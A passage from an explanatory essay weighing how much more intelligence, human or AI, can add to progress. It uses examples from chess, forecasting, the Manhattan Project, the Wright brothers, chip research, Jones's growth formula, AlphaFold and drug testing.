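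Smith suggests that people may have nearly reached the limit in a few kinds of thinking, such as finding patterns in sparse data and turning them into judgement. He observes that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when talking about mathematics, but would sound like any fairly smart person when recommending a film or a place for lunch. AI might surpass Tao at mathematics without ever becoming much better than thoughtful people at making such recommendations.

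The returns to greater intelligence can vary between tasks. Suppose the best restaurant in town would give someone 10 points of enjoyment, and a sensible friend's recommendations average 9. No adviser could add more than 1 point to that average, because any further improvement would require better cooking. A mathematician who has solved a few of the open problems in her field has far more to gain from greater intelligence.

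Smith also quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think few real-world tasks are like chess, where machines far outperform people. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because most of the remaining error is noise. They may be right, but people could once have said that no one would do meaningfully better than professional intelligence analysts, and the superforecasters then did.

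As an informal test, Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, suggests talking to Claude Fable 5 for an hour, then to your ten smartest friends. He expects people to find the model only incrementally smarter. But people can notice only the improvements they are able to judge. A chess beginner would lose quickly to both a club champion and Stockfish, and might not realise that Stockfish would easily beat the champion.

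The state of the economy doesn't settle the question either, because it might look the same whether more intelligence would add little, other inputs were scarce, or companies needed more time to adapt. American factories didn't get large productivity gains from electric motors until about 40 years after the first power stations opened, mainly because the factories had to be redesigned around the motors.

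Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, focuses on scarce inputs in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times, October 2026). He notes that Los Alamos, where many of the world's best physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's nearly $2 billion cost, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory, told Congress that the bomb could not have been built without scientists, but that scientists alone could not have built it.

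But the share of the budget does not measure how much the thinking was worth, because without that 4%, the other spending would have produced no bomb. Better ideas can also reduce how much industry a project needs. Gas centrifuges, which engineers perfected later, enrich uranium with roughly a fiftieth of the electricity that the wartime method of gaseous diffusion used. But engineers needed years of experiments to make them work, which also supports Mukunda's point about speed.

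Mukunda's account of the first aeroplane supports both sides too. Samuel Langley had $50,000 from the government and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his plane fell into the Potomac. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and designed a plane that the pilot could constantly correct. He concludes that intelligence needs fast, clear feedback. But the Wrights built the wind tunnel to get that feedback, which was an intelligent choice and helped them beat a rival with far more money.

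### Harder ideas and more researchers

Mukunda also argues that adding to knowledge gets harder as it accumulates. He cites research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of components on a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Whether this is a diminishing return depends on the scale. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 200 transistors per square millimetre, and leading chips now have more than 100 million. A doubling now adds about 500,000 times as many transistors per square millimetre as it did then. Each researcher contributes a much smaller percentage increase than before but many more transistors.

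The economist Charles Jones described this kind of research with a formula in 1995, which Ord uses to study AI:

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and is lower when researchers duplicate more of each other's work. The exponent β is greater than 0 and is higher when good ideas become hard to find more quickly. If the number of researchers stays fixed, technology grows more slowly than exponentially.

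AI could change this by adding researchers. Smith thinks the most obvious advantage of machine intelligence is that people can replicate it by building more data centres, while the number of human minds depends on the birth rate. Better technology also lets the same computers run more AI researchers. If A measures how efficiently AI systems use computation, doubling A doubles the number of researchers those computers can run, and the rate of progress then depends on A^(1 + λ − β).

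Suppose λ is 0.7. If β is 0.5, doubling A makes progress 2.3 times as fast, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If β is 1, doubling A makes progress only 1.6 times as fast, so each doubling takes longer. In both cases ideas get harder to find, but in the first case the growing number of researchers more than makes up for it.

Ord stresses that this is a model of more labour, not greater intelligence. A million copies of an average chess player might not find a move that only a grandmaster would see. He also doubts that the cycle of improvement could become arbitrarily fast. An AI system can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but better pre-training takes months and a new way of making chips can take decades. He thinks progress could speed up until the cycle was as short as possible, continue at that rate for a while, and then slow as it approached some limit.

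### When a small advantage is enough

A slight lead in intelligence could matter a great deal even if intelligence can rise only a little further. Hutter suggests that among agents near the maximum of his scale, a tiny difference might determine which survives or holds power. He compares this to a race won by a fraction of a second, but admits the analogy is weak.

Repetition can make a small advantage decisive. Suppose one of two traders makes the better prediction 51% of the time. Over 10,001 independent predictions, that trader has about a 98% chance of being better more often than the other. Raising the 51% to 52% would add only 2 percentage points to that chance, so the first small advantage is worth much more than the next, unless the rival improves too. But one trader's gain may be the other's loss, so a high return to winning does not mean that more intelligence brings much progress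 overall.

In other fields, the scarce input may be easier to get. Luuk accepts that his argument is weakest where tests run on computers. Mukunda likewise thinks AI is most powerful in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, where feedback is fast and clear. He expects returns to fall as such fields run out and people apply AI to problems like curing cancer, where experiments on living things take years.

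That conclusion assumes that slow fields stay slow. Finding a protein's shape in a laboratory could take months or years, but AlphaFold can often predict it in minutes, so it can replace many experiments. AlphaFold needed decades of laboratory measurements to learn from, and biologists still check important predictions.

Amodei thinks that tools for measuring or altering living things matter more than anything else in biology. In a passage quoted by the website Brothers Judd, he estimates that major discoveries, often tools of this kind, come about once a year and may account for more than half of the field's progress. If he is right, a more intelligent system could speed up biology most by inventing such tools, and would not be limited to the experiments people do now.

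Even with greater intelligence, researchers would probably still have to wait for some test results. Suppose each drug candidate takes six years to test, and researchers test them one after another. If each has a 10% chance of working, finding one that works will take 60 years on average. Choosing better candidates, so that each has a 50% chance, would cut the average to 12 years, a saving of 48. Perfect choices would save only six more. A rich company could also test ten of the original candidates at once, which would give it a 65% chance of finding a working drug within six years. For that company, better choices would mostly save money, and only faster testing could bring the wait below six years.
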